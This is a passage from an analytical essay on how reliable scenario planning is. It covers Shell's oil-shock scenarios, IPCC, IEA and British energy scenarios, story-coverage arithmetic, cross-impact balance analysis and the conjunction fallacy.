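Shell's first experimental set, written in 1971, had four scenarios. One continued existing plans. In another, producer governments tripled their tax on oil; in a third, economic growth fell to half the expected rate; and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. According to Wack, all four had the producers' tax going up in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate their price agreement with the oil companies.

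The planners then studied the producers one at a time, asking how much oil each had and how much extra income it could usefully spend. Wack's team found no country with both vast reserves and a large, needy population, a combination that would have given it a strong reason to pump fast. Indonesia needed the money but had far less oil than Saudi Arabia, which would soon earn more than it could sensibly spend. The team concluded that the producers would hold back output and that prices would rise.

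The next set, of September 1972, had six scenarios in two families. In the three A scenarios, a supply disruption arrived in 1975. Private companies coped with it in one, governments intervened in another, and in the third nobody solved the problem and an energy crisis followed. In the three B scenarios, there was enough oil. The planners wrote these largely to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One required ten years of low growth, and in another everybody muddled through. The third depended on "three miracles": large discoveries in every oil province at once, producers willing to exhaust their reserves for money they could not spend, and no war or accident that required spare capacity.

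Shell's planners included the disruption in their scenarios, but their highest oil price was little more than half of what happened. In January 1971, according to Jefferson (2022), *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, they apparently could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later, their highest price was $6.15, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, had guessed $10 to $12 before joining, and says the price rose about as he expected.

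The planners also did not build their scenarios around the Arab-Israeli war that set off the embargo. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) points out that Shell's scenarios concerned producers' revenues and oil supply. The omission hardly mattered to an oil company, because a refinery runs short of crude whether the cause is a war or a tax dispute. It would have been damaging for a foreign ministry that used the same scenarios.

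### What the managers did

Shell's top managers decided to use scenarios in the central offices and larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries. The planners left those talks convinced that governments would react only after the event. Inside Shell, most of the critical decision centres did not act on the 1972 scenarios either. The economy was booming, and many executives did not want to slow the building of refineries and tankers.

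One action that people at Shell did trace to the scenarios turned out badly. In 1971 the planners had reasoned that higher oil prices would make coal and nuclear power more attractive. In 1973 Shell bought a half share in Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a gas-cooled reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought out its share in 1981. Jimmy Davidson, the head of group planning, recalled that the scenario work had "resulted directly" in the coal and nuclear investments. An assessment that credits the scenarios with Shell's readiness for the oil shock should therefore also count the reactor investment against them.

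Jefferson's own examples of influence are less dramatic and more convincing. He says the team mostly curbed unjustified enthusiasm for heavy investment. In 1975, he persuaded the chemicals planners that orders were rising because customers were restocking, not because of a general recovery.

### How far the witnesses agree

Nearly everyone who has told this story worked for Shell. Wack led the work he describes. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, two of whom worked for the company, wrote *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005). Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, also formerly of Shell, wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that the planners had "to some extent envisioned" the crises of the 1970s, which is a more modest claim than the legend. They add that Shell nearly shut down its scenario work at least three times, so its managers were not always persuaded of its value.

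Jefferson is an insider as well, but he disputes the legend. He describes Wack as a superb presenter who received credit for other people's research. He also calls Wack and his colleague Ted Newland "incorrigible optimists". In 1974 they took seriously the "New Belle Epoque", a scenario of renewed peace and prosperity that most of the team doubted. When Jefferson had a hunch in March 1976 that opponents would overthrow the Shah of Iran, only one member of the team supported him. His account needs some caution too, since it is a memoir in which he usually turns out to have been right.

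The witnesses disagree even about the origin of the team's best-known metaphor, "the rapids", which described the turbulent period Shell was about to enter. Wack places it in the 1973 scenarios. Jefferson says that a colleague, Gareth Price, thought of it and that it first appeared in October 1974. An admiring article in the magazine strategy+business says Wack coined it in 1975. The origin of the phrase matters little, but memories that differ this much about it are poor evidence for why a company made its decisions.

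The planners' figures and Wack's detailed description support the narrow claim that, before October 1973, Shell had a set of scenarios that included a supply disruption and much higher prices. The claim that this is why Shell did better than its rivals is based mainly on people's recollections.

### Shell's later sets

The table compares later Shell scenarios, mostly as Jefferson describes them, with events of the following decades. "Present" and "partly" have the same meanings as they did for the intelligence reports.

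| Event | What Shell's planners had written | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth of nuclear power | A "nuclear disappointment" case, January 1976 | Present |
| Iranian revolution, 1979 | A coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia as a possible "accident", June 1978 | Partly |
| Oil price fall, 1986 | A sharp rise, then a fall, in "Hard Times", November 1979 | Present |
| US failure to ratify the Kyoto climate treaty | The same, in "People Power", 1998 | Present |
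| Fall in solar costs | Solar and other renewables cheaper than fossil fuels in many places by 2020, in "New Frontiers", 1992 | Present |
| World financial crisis, 2008 | Not established | Open |
| Growth of US shale production | Not established | Open |

The last two events fell within the period covered by Shell's scenario sets of 1992, 1995 and 1998, which all ran to 2020. Jefferson mentions neither event when he describes those sets, but the sets may still have included them, because he describes mainly what they contained about the shift away from fossil fuels.

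The fall in oil prices, to $10 a barrel by April 1986, is the best example after 1973 of Shell's scenarios helping it prepare. According to The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*, which draws on the Shell executive Arie de Geus, managers already had plans for surviving such a fall. Shell announced two new North Sea oil fields while other companies announced layoffs. Jefferson had used "Hard Times" in 1981 to talk Shell's European refining business out of an expansion, yet he complains that Wack and Newland did not prepare soon enough for the price collapse. Both accounts may be right, because the 1979 scenario came from Shell's European organisation in The Hague, while Wack and Newland worked at the company's centre.

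The solar entry is the most impressive, given how long the planners had been watching the technology. In January 1977 they expected solar to be the only alternative to oil whose costs would fall steeply, and to have no major impact before the first few decades of the twenty-first century, which is roughly what happened.

Shell also seems to have benefited from scenarios that did not predict changes in the Russian energy market. Vecchiato found that its managers noticed and reacted to those changes faster than other foreign companies did. The scenarios had shaped the managers' beliefs about the market, and in 2009 Shell became the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia. This supports Wack's change of aim, but moving early isn't always a lasting advantage. Shell gave up its main Russian gas venture after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

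### Why the successes are the ones people know

Shell's record looks much better than that of the intelligence reports, but journalists looking for failures picked many of the events used to judge the reports, while former planners picked most of the events used to judge Shell. Shell's own forty-year history includes chapters called "Shell's 1973 oil shock scenario success" and "The secret of success".

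Companies also have little reason to publish a set of scenarios that missed what happened. Suppose 200 companies write scenarios and, by luck alone, ten of them include the next major shock to their industry. Six of those ten publish an account of their scenarios, but only four of the other 190 do. A reader who finds these ten accounts, six of them successes, would conclude that the method works 60 per cent of the time, when it worked for only 5 per cent of the companies.

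The same thing can happen within one company. Jefferson lists a dozen Shell scenario publications between January 1973 and March 1981, several of them with more than one scenario. In April 1980 alone, managers received scenarios for a manageable crisis, an unmanageable crisis and a "Fragile Accommodation", along with a set of "OPEC Compromises". With so many scenarios, somebody looking back will probably find one that fits what happened, but a manager in 1980 had to decide which to act on.

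Failed scenarios that are missing from the record are hard to recover. Britain had more than 40 energy models by 1980, but many belonged to government bodies or energy companies that never published them. An outsider with access to every scenario set a company wrote, including the forgotten ones, could test more fairly what the scenarios left out.

### The climate panel's emissions scenarios

Scenarios with numbers are harder to interpret generously, because a later figure either falls within the set's range or doesn't. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, published emissions scenarios running to 2100. The writers considered every combination of two uncertainties, which were whether the world would become more global or more regional, and whether people would prioritize economic growth or social and environmental goals. Six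 modelling teams turned the resulting stories into 40 quantitative scenarios.

Van Vuuren and O'Neill (2006) compared the most widely used of these, the IPCC's SRES scenarios, with data for 1990 to 2000 and with newer projections in *The consistency of IPCC's SRES scenarios to recent literature and recent projections*. They found the scenarios largely consistent with both. However, some scenarios had much higher sulphur dioxide emissions than either the data or the newer projections. Others had rather high population growth, high economic growth in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, or somewhat high carbon dioxide emissions in the short term.

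This test was easy to pass because it covered only one decade of the scenarios' 110 years, and most of that decade was over before the teams finished their calculations. The panel had also replaced the models' differing emissions figures for 1990 and 2000 with a common average, so the emissions data could not show which scenario came closest.

Van Vuuren and O'Neill were careful not to claim that the set covered everything. More of its four scenario families had high economic growth than low, and later researchers questioned whether these were the most internally consistent stories available. The panel left climate policy out of every scenario to show what would happen without it. That is useful to a government deciding whether to act, but a coal company that treated the set as its full range of futures would have overlooked the main political threat to its business.

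Modelling groups now routinely check scenarios against past data. *Historical Vetting*, from IAMC, a consortium of groups that model climate and the economy together, rejects a scenario if its figures for past years, such as emissions, coal use and solar capacity, do not match reality. This removes scenarios that have become impossible, but it cannot reveal a future that all the remaining ones omit.

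### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, publishes new scenarios every year. Some follow current policies, while others start from a goal, such as the Paris Agreement's limits on warming, and work out how the energy system could reach it. The Honest Broker's *Hits and Misses* (2025), by the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., draws on Lopez and colleagues' comparison of these scenarios with what happened between 1993 and 2022.

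Total world energy demand stayed close to the scenarios based on current policies. The solar capacity added each year far exceeded even the amounts in the goal-based scenarios, which were meant to describe a much greener world. Nuclear plants have generated less electricity since 2010 than in any goal-based scenario. The agency's 2006 to 2008 editions projected a massive increase in coal-fired electricity, which the modellers had cut substantially by 2010.

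An accurate total was little help to anyone deciding whether to build a power station, because they needed to know which sources would be cheap. The agency's greener alternative didn't solve the problem, since a reader who took it as the upper limit for solar would still have planned for too little. Pielke thinks the modellers relied too much on what seemed plausible at the time, and suggests that asking "what if?" may work better for fast-changing technologies.

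In 1992, Shell's planners wrote a sentence about solar power being cheap in 2020. They didn't need a model to produce that result. The sentence was also easier to get right because it gave a date and a comparison with fossil fuels but no quantity.

### British energy scenarios

The fullest test comes from Britain. *Energy scenario choices*, by Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, examined twelve national scenario exercises from 1978 to 2002. Seven gave enough detail to compare their totals for primary energy demand, meaning the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion into electricity or petrol. Together, the seven covered a range that included the path demand actually followed.

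Individual exercises did worse. The first, a 1978 government paper, offered a single forecast and described it as covering "a wide range of possible futures". In 1995 the Department of Trade and Industry combined three rates of economic growth with two oil prices and expected the resulting six scenarios to contain the likely range of outcomes, but demand fell outside all six. The same thing happened when the department reused the design in 2000. The low-energy scenarios of the campaign group Friends of the Earth had seemed extreme, but they came closer to actual demand than the official 1979 forecast did.

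The seven exercises together got the total right but missed much of what produced it. In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments privatised the gas and electricity industries and opened them to competition, and none of the exercises from that time included this. Heavy industry closed or moved abroad, which barely featured in the scenarios. Every exercise had steady economic growth with no recessions, but the 2008 financial crisis later cut energy demand substantially.

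The scenario writers also largely missed the switch from coal to gas in power stations in the 1990s, although everyone in the industry knew the technology. The accepted view was that gas was too valuable to burn for electricity. Only one scenario, from a 1982 University of Birmingham model, included the role gas would play. The modellers had ruled out nuclear power, so something else had to replace it. Britain never abandoned nuclear power, but the scenario was still useful because it exposed the mistake about gas.

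Trutnevyte and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. Scenario writers varied whatever people were worried about at the time: oil prices after the crises of the 1970s, nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and emissions once climate negotiations began. They also varied things that could be entered into a model. A growth rate is easy to change from 1.75 to 2.75 per cent, but there is no obvious number for the sale of a nationalised industry. Similarly, the European Environment Agency compared 22 scenario studies and reports that none of the model-based exercises included a surprise.

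Missing the causes matters because governments act on them. Most of the British exercises after 1997 relied on climate policy to reduce emissions. Emissions did fall between 1990 and 2010, but recession, industrial decline and the switch to gas caused much of the fall. A minister who saw only that emissions were close to plan could easily have overestimated how well the policies were working.

### A right total with the wrong parts

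*Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to more than 80 British scenarios from 2002 to 2009. Final energy demand, the energy that reaches users, fell from 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2002 to 116 million in 2022. Only one scenario came close, "Red", which researchers at the Tyndall Centre, a climate research organisation, wrote in 2005.

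The Tyndall scenarios were much less accurate about home heating. In all of them, electricity supplied at least 55 per cent of household energy by 2022. The real share was 24 per cent, hardly more than the 22 per cent of 2002, because most homes kept their gas boilers. Total household energy use fell by just under a third. The table below rounds this fall to 30 per cent, and its bottom row shows a scenario that gets the household total exactly right but has the Tyndall share of electricity.

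| Household energy use (2002 total = 100) | Electricity | Gas and other fuels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, actual | 22.0 | 78.0 | 100 |
| 2022, actual | 16.8 | 53.2 | 70 |
| 2022, scenario | 38.5 | 31.5 | 70 |

The scenario has 21.7 units too much electricity and 21.7 too little of everything else, so the errors cancel and the total is correct. A company that planned its local power network around the scenario would have prepared for 2.3 times as much electricity as households used. A gas supplier would have expected to lose about 40 per cent of the business it in fact kept.

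Gharde and colleagues found that the wider group of scenarios overestimated new technology and underestimated technology that already worked. Most of the scenarios had power stations capturing their carbon dioxide on a large scale by 2022, which Britain still did not have in 2025. Renewable capacity grew more than tenfold in twenty years, faster than in most of the scenarios. All of them still had coal power in 2022, with or without carbon capture. Britain did burn a little coal that year, but the scenarios missed the move away from coal, and the last coal-fired power station closed in 2024.

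The study's results call for caution for two reasons. Most of these scenarios described 2050, so the researchers estimated figures for 2022 by drawing a straight line from the starting year to 2050. A scenario in which change came early or late would look wrong on this test even if it were right about 2050. The researchers also work at the Tyndall Centre, which wrote the scenario that performed best, though they report its failures on coal and household heating as openly as its successes.

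The Tyndall Centre (2026) later held a workshop on why British scenarios had been so narrow. Its reasons include who commissioned the work, a bias towards the status quo, and the dominance of models built around energy supply. If that is right, running the same models again for the same clients would not widen the range of scenarios much.

### Do scenarios help the organisations that use them?

An incomplete set could still be worth having if organisations that use scenarios do better than those that don't. The European Environment Agency looked for evidence of this in its 2009 review of 52 evaluative works. Although scenario planning began at RAND, the RAND researchers who carried out the underlying study found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims often made about its benefits. They noted that advocates often cite a few "classic" corporate stories as proof.

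Apart from laboratory tests of individual judgement, the few studies that evaluated effectiveness generally found scenarios useful, but most were about what participants learned or how a workshop went. The review found only one empirical study that measured the performance of organisations. It covered two British industries, water supply and computer consulting, and found that firms that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital.

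That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the scenarios caused the profits. A prosperous firm can more easily afford a planning department, and a well-run firm may plan carefully but make money for other reasons. Advocates also say that scenarios help organisations find strategies that hold up across many futures. The reviewers found no study that had thoroughly tested this by checking how organisations fared after using scenarios.

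## Why does a coherent story crowd out likelier futures?

A two-axis matrix covers every possible future if each axis has two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Suppose a ferry company builds one from the price of fuel (above or below some figure) and the number of tourists (more or fewer than today). Whatever happens will fall into one of the four boxes, so their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. The scenarios cover fewer futures once the company turns the boxes into stories, because a story needs events, and each event excludes the futures in which it doesn't happen.

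Say each story adds eight details, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it. The chance that events in a box follow its story in every detail is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁸ ≈ 17 per cent.

The figure is the same in every box, so the four stories together also cover 17 per cent. None of the stories covers the other 83 per cent, although it lies within the matrix.

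| Details in each story | Coverage if each is 80% likely | Coverage if each is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 64% | 81% |
| 4 | 41% | 66% |
| 8 | 17% | 43% |
| 16 | 3% | 19% |

The writers may have picked the likelier option at every step without making a mistake, and each story may be the likeliest version in its box. If the eight details are independent and each has one alternative, a box contains 256 versions of its story. The published version has a 17 per cent chance, and the eight next likeliest have about 4 per cent each. Covering half of the probability would take nine stories per box, or 36 across the four boxes.

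### When the missing futures matter

Most of the missing 83 per cent is usually harmless. If the details are independent, at least six of the eight come true about 80 per cent of the time, and the ones that fail may have no bearing on the decision. The ferry stories might name a transport minister or give the year in which a rival changes its timetable, but neither affects which ships to buy. If none of the eight details affects that choice, the stories are as good a guide as the bare boxes, and if only one does, the relevant coverage is 80 per cent.

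Leaving out a single detail can still leave planners badly prepared. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a bridge to the island will open before the new ships wear out. In every box, the bridge is more likely not to open, so all four stories leave it out. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but the set omits a one-in-five possibility that would make any new ship a bad purchase. Putting the bridge into one story would prepare the planners better, even though, if the boxes are equally likely, it would lower the chance that some story comes true in full from 17 to 14 per cent.

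People can also lose sight of the boxes once the stories are written. The European Environment Agency describes a study in which the researchers van 't Klooster and van Asselt attended more than 20 meetings of a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. Stakeholders largely rejected the idea that two axes could capture the future. The team then presented the axes as scaffolding to be removed once the stories were finished, which would have removed the only part of the exercise that covered all the possibilities. Some members wanted to keep the axes.

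### What makes a plot worth telling

Writers may also be drawn to details that make a good plot. Bostrom (2002) called this the "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks*, a philosopher's survey of the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential. Much of what people hear about the future comes from films, television and novels. If that shapes what they find realistic, they will overestimate how likely entertaining futures are, because those seem familiar.

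Bostrom's example is the sudden extinction of humanity, without warning and with no other civilisation to take over. This may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an invasion of robot warriors, but few films show it because it would be dull to watch. Bostrom argued that someone who suspects this bias should give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

What makes a plot worth telling has little to do with how likely it is. A plot needs conflict, motives and an ending that follows from what came before. Readers would feel cheated if a main character died of a stroke just before the climax, but Franklin Roosevelt died of one less than a month before Germany surrendered.

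In a made-up case with 20 possible futures, four have a 12 per cent chance each and sixteen have a 3.25 per cent chance each. Writers who choose the four most likely futures have a 48 per cent chance of including the one that happens. If a plot's appeal is unrelated to its probability, writers who choose the four best plots are in effect drawing at random, and have a 20 per cent chance on average.

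Bostrom supposed that this bias exists but did not measure it. It is also hard to correct for, because some dramatic things do happen, and a person who decides to trust vivid futures less still has to decide how much less. Bostrom's own rough ranking of the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct, which he offered mainly as a basis for discussion, puts the deliberate release of self-replicating microscopic robots first, above both nuclear war and engineered germs. The vividness of the robots may or may not have influenced that ranking.

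The same list has an entry called "Something unforeseen", a residual category for possibilities that nobody has thought of. A set made up only of stories can't include this category, because nobody can write a story about an event they have not imagined, and the omission is easy to overlook when the stories are absorbing.

### Trends that look like opposites

A matrix can leave out futures even before anyone adds a story. The ferry company's axes run from low to high, which leaves no gaps, but many axes run from one trend to its supposed opposite, like the climate panel's axis from a more global world to a more regional one. A world where trade becomes more global while politics becomes more regional has no obvious place on that axis. Putting it in the middle makes it look like a world in which not much has changed.

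Postma and Liebl (2005) argue in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?* that scenario planning in the Shell tradition tends to leave out important developments because it requires every event to have a cause in the story and the story to be internally consistent. Planners who apply both requirements tend to discard any combination in which a trend and its countertrend grow at the same time, because it looks like a mistake. Postma and Liebl call such a combination a "paradoxical trend" and think it can shape the future as much as any other force.

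Inflation and unemployment in the 1970s are a well-known example. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published almost a century of British data in which wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Many economists and officials came to believe that a government could reduce either inflation or unemployment by accepting more of the other. A planner who held this view in the mid-1960s would have ruled out any scenario in which both were high. Between 1965 and 1975, American unemployment rose from 4.5 to 8.5 per cent, and inflation rose from under 2 per cent to about 9.

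Economists could have imagined high inflation alongside high unemployment, which contradicted a theory about the economy but was logically possible. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off between the two would break down once people came to expect inflation.

Some consistency checks are indispensable. A scenario in which every country exports more than it imports is useless, because one country's exports are another's imports. A check like this removes only impossible futures, but a check on causes removes any future that contradicts the planners' theory. That includes the futures in which the theory turns out to be wrong, which are the ones they will be least prepared for. The European Environment Agency adds that claims of inconsistency can be highly subjective and may not hold up when a larger group discusses them.

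One remedy Postma and Liebl discuss is to write inconsistent scenarios on purpose. Planners combine elements that seem incompatible, then examine the assumptions that made them seem so. A planner in 1965 who had to explain high inflation alongside high unemployment would have needed to find something that could raise both, such as expensive oil.

### Checking a combination piece by piece

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, checks consistency without relying on how a whole story feels. Analysts first collect judgements from experts, stakeholders or published research about how the parts of a system affect one another, according to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre where the method originated. These judgements form a network, and the analysts look for the combinations that satisfy a formal rule.

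In a small example based on the economy of the 1970s, the analyst first lists the factors and the states each can take: oil is cheap or expensive, inflation is low or high, and unemployment is low or high. That makes eight combinations.

Next, the analyst judges how strongly each state favours (plus score) or hinders (minus score) each state of the other factors. The scores below are invented.

| If this is the case | Low inflation | High inflation | Low unemployment | High unemployment |
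|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap oil | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Dear oil | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Low inflation | | | −1 | +1 |
| High inflation | | | +1 | −1 |
| Low unemployment | −1 | +1 | | |
| High unemployment | +1 | −1 | | |

The bottom four rows express the trade-off that people saw in Phillips's data. Oil has no columns because the example assumes that nothing in the domestic economy affects its price, so either state of oil is acceptable.

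For each combination, the analyst then adds up the support that each state receives from the others. A combination is consistent if each of its states scores at least as high as the alternative state for the same factor.

One possible scenario combines expensive oil, high inflation and low unemployment. High inflation scores +2 from expensive oil and +1 from low unemployment, a total of +3, while low inflation scores −3, so high inflation fits the other two elements. Low unemployment scores −2 from expensive oil and +1 from high inflation, a total of −1, while high unemployment scores +1. The other elements push unemployment up, so the combination is inconsistent and the analyst drops it.

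The combination of expensive oil, high inflation and high unemployment passes because each element is supported by the rest. High inflation gets +2 from oil and −1 from high unemployment, for a total of +1, against −1 for low inflation. High unemployment gets +2 from oil and −1 from high inflation, so it also totals +1, against −1 for low unemployment. Of the other six combinations, only cheap oil with low inflation and low unemployment also passes.

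If the analyst deletes the two oil rows, the results reverse. High inflation with low unemployment now passes, as does low inflation with high unemployment, and the two combinations that passed before now fail. A planner who thought only about the trade-off would have been right to call high inflation with high unemployment inconsistent given what was in the table, but the table mistakenly left out oil.

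The result also depends on the scores. If the analyst changes the 2s in the oil rows to 1s, several totals tie and six of the eight combinations pass. Experts who share a wrong belief will write it into the table. But anyone who disagrees can find the score, change it and see how the result changes, which is hard to do with a storyline.

A person can check eight combinations by hand, but thirteen factors with three states each have 3¹³ combinations, about 1.6 million, so real applications need a computer. A workshop that writes four stories considers only a tiny fraction of those combinations, and the participants choose them by what seems to go together.

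### The climate panel's storylines

The emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000 were a good test because so many experts had worked on them. The IPCC called all 40 "equally valid" and gave them no probabilities. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balances to score the four storylines behind the scenarios. They also generated a very large number of other combinations of the same kinds of assumptions and ranked them all by internal consistency.

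The four storylines varied widely in consistency. The method also revealed a type of future the panel had underrepresented, in which the world develops by burning a lot of carbon.

Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detail from the doctoral research that led to the paper. Some of the panel's scenarios described self-reinforcing trends that could last, while others described unstable conditions that a world would only pass through. Some futures with very high carbon use, possibly with higher emissions than any the panel discussed, were "perfectly internally consistent". They remained so when Schweizer varied the underlying judgements, so the result did not depend on one or two debatable scores.

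One of the panel's four scenario families originally included a group based on coal and another based on oil and gas. According to the IPCC, the March 2000 session that approved the summary for policymakers merged them into a single "fossil intensive" group. The individual scenarios remained, but readers of the summary now saw one fossil-fuel group out of six instead of two out of seven.

Schweizer also found a weakness in the scenarios with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions. They became much more consistent when the judgements gave global environmental policy a stronger influence on the energy system. Because the panel had excluded climate policy, its writers had described a world with clean energy but without one of the main things that might sustain it, and the story evidently still seemed convincing enough to publish.

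Readers judge a story's coherence by asking whether each event could lead to the next. Consistency in Weimer-Jehle's sense depends on how all the elements affect one another, including how later ones affect earlier ones. In a story about the combination that failed the test above, expensive oil raises prices, rising prices persuade people to spend before their money loses value, and firms hire more staff to meet the demand. Each step is believable, but by the time readers reach the hiring, they have probably forgotten that expensive oil also forces firms to cut jobs. A consistent combination can also sound wrong at first, as high inflation with high unemployment did.

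The scores are human judgements too, so a storyline that conflicts with them isn't necessarily wrong. Lloyd and Schweizer (2014), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that cross-impact balances are more objective than the usual ways of settling a storyline's logic. Schweizer advocates the method, but the argument is persuasive on at least one point, that other people can inspect and repeat the reasoning.

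A consistent future isn't necessarily likely. When Schweizer wrote, emissions were tracking the highest rates the panel had considered, but their growth later slowed. Planners also shouldn't ignore every inconsistent combination. A housing bubble undermines itself, which is why it bursts, but it can easily last longer than a five-year plan and ruin a company that considered only stable futures.

The most consistent combinations may also differ from one another in only one factor. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict concluded that the method should be useful for climate scenarios and would be more useful alongside techniques that ensure variety. The method also cannot add a factor that nobody listed, and informal methods may do better here. The European Environment Agency summarises a comparison of 22 studies, eleven of which included a discontinuity, a sudden break from existing trends.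 Ten of those eleven had used intuitive methods, which rely on group discussion.

### The case for telling a story anyway

Stories are useful because readers can follow and remember the order of events, and critics can point to the step that fails. Planners could avoid most of these problems by publishing boxes with no stories in them or a ranked list of a million combinations, but few people would read or remember the list.

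Workshops for a Southern California water agency provide some evidence on this. Groves and colleagues at RAND presented the uncertainties of climate change to the agency's managers, technical staff and elected officials in three ways: traditional scenarios, forecasts with probabilities, and "scenario discovery", which uses computer analysis to identify the scenarios that matter for a plan. According to the European Environment Agency's summary, participants found the traditional scenarios easiest to understand and to explain to decision-makers, but these gave them less of the information they needed for planning. They rated scenario discovery the most valuable for choosing between plans and the hardest to explain.

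Participants also thought that the traditional scenarios conveyed information most objectively and that scenario discovery did so least. This is a little worrying because traditional scenarios depend heavily on their writers' choices. Ratings from one agency aren't conclusive, but they fit the researcher Cynthia Selin's suggestion, reported in the same review, that people trust a scenario partly because it builds on metaphors and beliefs they already have. Extra detail also tends to make a story more believable, even though it makes it less probable.

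The AI 2027 team defend concreteness mainly as a way to think. On their website they argue that describing the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. They also wanted to commit to definite predictions, so that critics could say where they disagreed and everyone could check later who had been right. This is a good argument, because an engineer can dispute the claim that a company will have a certain amount of computing power by a certain month more easily than the claim that AI progress will be fast.

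In 2021, Kokotajlo gave another reason in the introduction to his earlier story. Most authors know how a story will end and arrange events to get there, whereas real events have no planned ending and don't happen in order to entertain anyone or prove a point. Writing a scenario forwards, without choosing the ending first, should therefore give some protection against the good-story bias.

In *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, Wright, Bradfield and Cairns call writing scenarios forwards, from causes to outcomes, "downhill thinking" because it comes easily. They expect it to produce scenarios that are plausible but not very surprising, because writers rely on causes familiar from the past and on whatever is in the news. In the alternative they describe, planners imagine an extreme success or failure for each of the organisation's objectives and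 work back to what could cause it. The planners then try to make the outcome even more extreme, and if they think that is impossible, they have to write down why.

The ferry planners would have found the bridge this way. If they had been asked how the company could lose nearly all its passengers, one of them would have mentioned a bridge within minutes, even though "no bridge" was the likelier course in all four stories. Kokotajlo's objection doesn't really apply here, because he was criticising writers who choose an ending and bend events towards it. Planners can reason backwards to find which outcomes would hurt them, then write forwards to test whether a believable path leads to them.

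Criticism can make a concrete story much more likely to come true. In the eight-detail example, if critics correct the weak steps until each detail is 90 per cent likely, coverage rises from 17 to 43 per cent. Cutting four of the details would raise it to 41 per cent, but would leave critics less to work on. "AI 2027" contains far more than eight details, so the chance that all of it comes true is tiny however good the individual guesses are, as its team's wide range for the timing implies. Correcting one path also doesn't describe the others. The team seem to have recognised this, because they invited readers to write competing scenarios and announced prizes for the best.

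## Do people judge better or worse after working with scenarios?

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether extra detail makes a story seem likelier even to professionals at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, and published the results in 1983. Most of the 115 participants worked as analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and this suspension of relations.

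The average estimate for the version with the invasion was more than three times as high. That version can't be more likely, because every future that contains both an invasion and a break in relations also contains a break in relations. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The table gives the average estimates as geometric means, which a few very high guesses affect less than they would an ordinary average.

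| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in US–Soviet relations: 0.14% | The same break and a Soviet invasion of Poland: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in American oil use: 0.22% | The same fall and a dramatic rise in oil prices: 0.36% |
| 245 students | North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes a flood that deadly: 3.1% |

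People who judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone seem to do so largely because the events are linked, and a scenario writer's job is to supply such links. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Fifty-eight per cent wrongly chose the second. When another group was given the same question with the age attached to an unrelated Mr G., only 29 per cent made the mistake.

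The students were not simply misreading the question as one about the chance of a heart attack among men over 55. When Tversky and Kahneman put that question to a separate group, the average answer was 59 per cent, whereas people who had committed the fallacy in an earlier version had given 45 per cent. Because "probable" can mean something like "believable" in everyday speech, the researchers also ran a test that left the word out. They offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose came up in repeated rolls of a die. One sequence was a copy of another with an extra colour at the front, so it could never win unless the shorter one won too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent still chose the longer one.

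The Istanbul result doesn't show which group of forecasters was closer to the truth. Those who saw only the break in relations may have guessed too low because they couldn't think of what might cause it, and reading about the invasion may have reminded the others of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

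### Plans that work and plans that fail

A plan usually succeeds in one way, through a series of likely steps, but can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman therefore expected scenarios to make people overestimate the chance of success. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* describes the general pattern, in which people overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90 per cent likely, will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events, each 10 per cent likely, will happen. If the events are independent, the true chances are about 48 and 52 per cent.

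Something is slightly more likely than not to go wrong in a story where seven good things happen in a row, yet the story sounds very likely. No single failure looks likely enough to get its own scenario.

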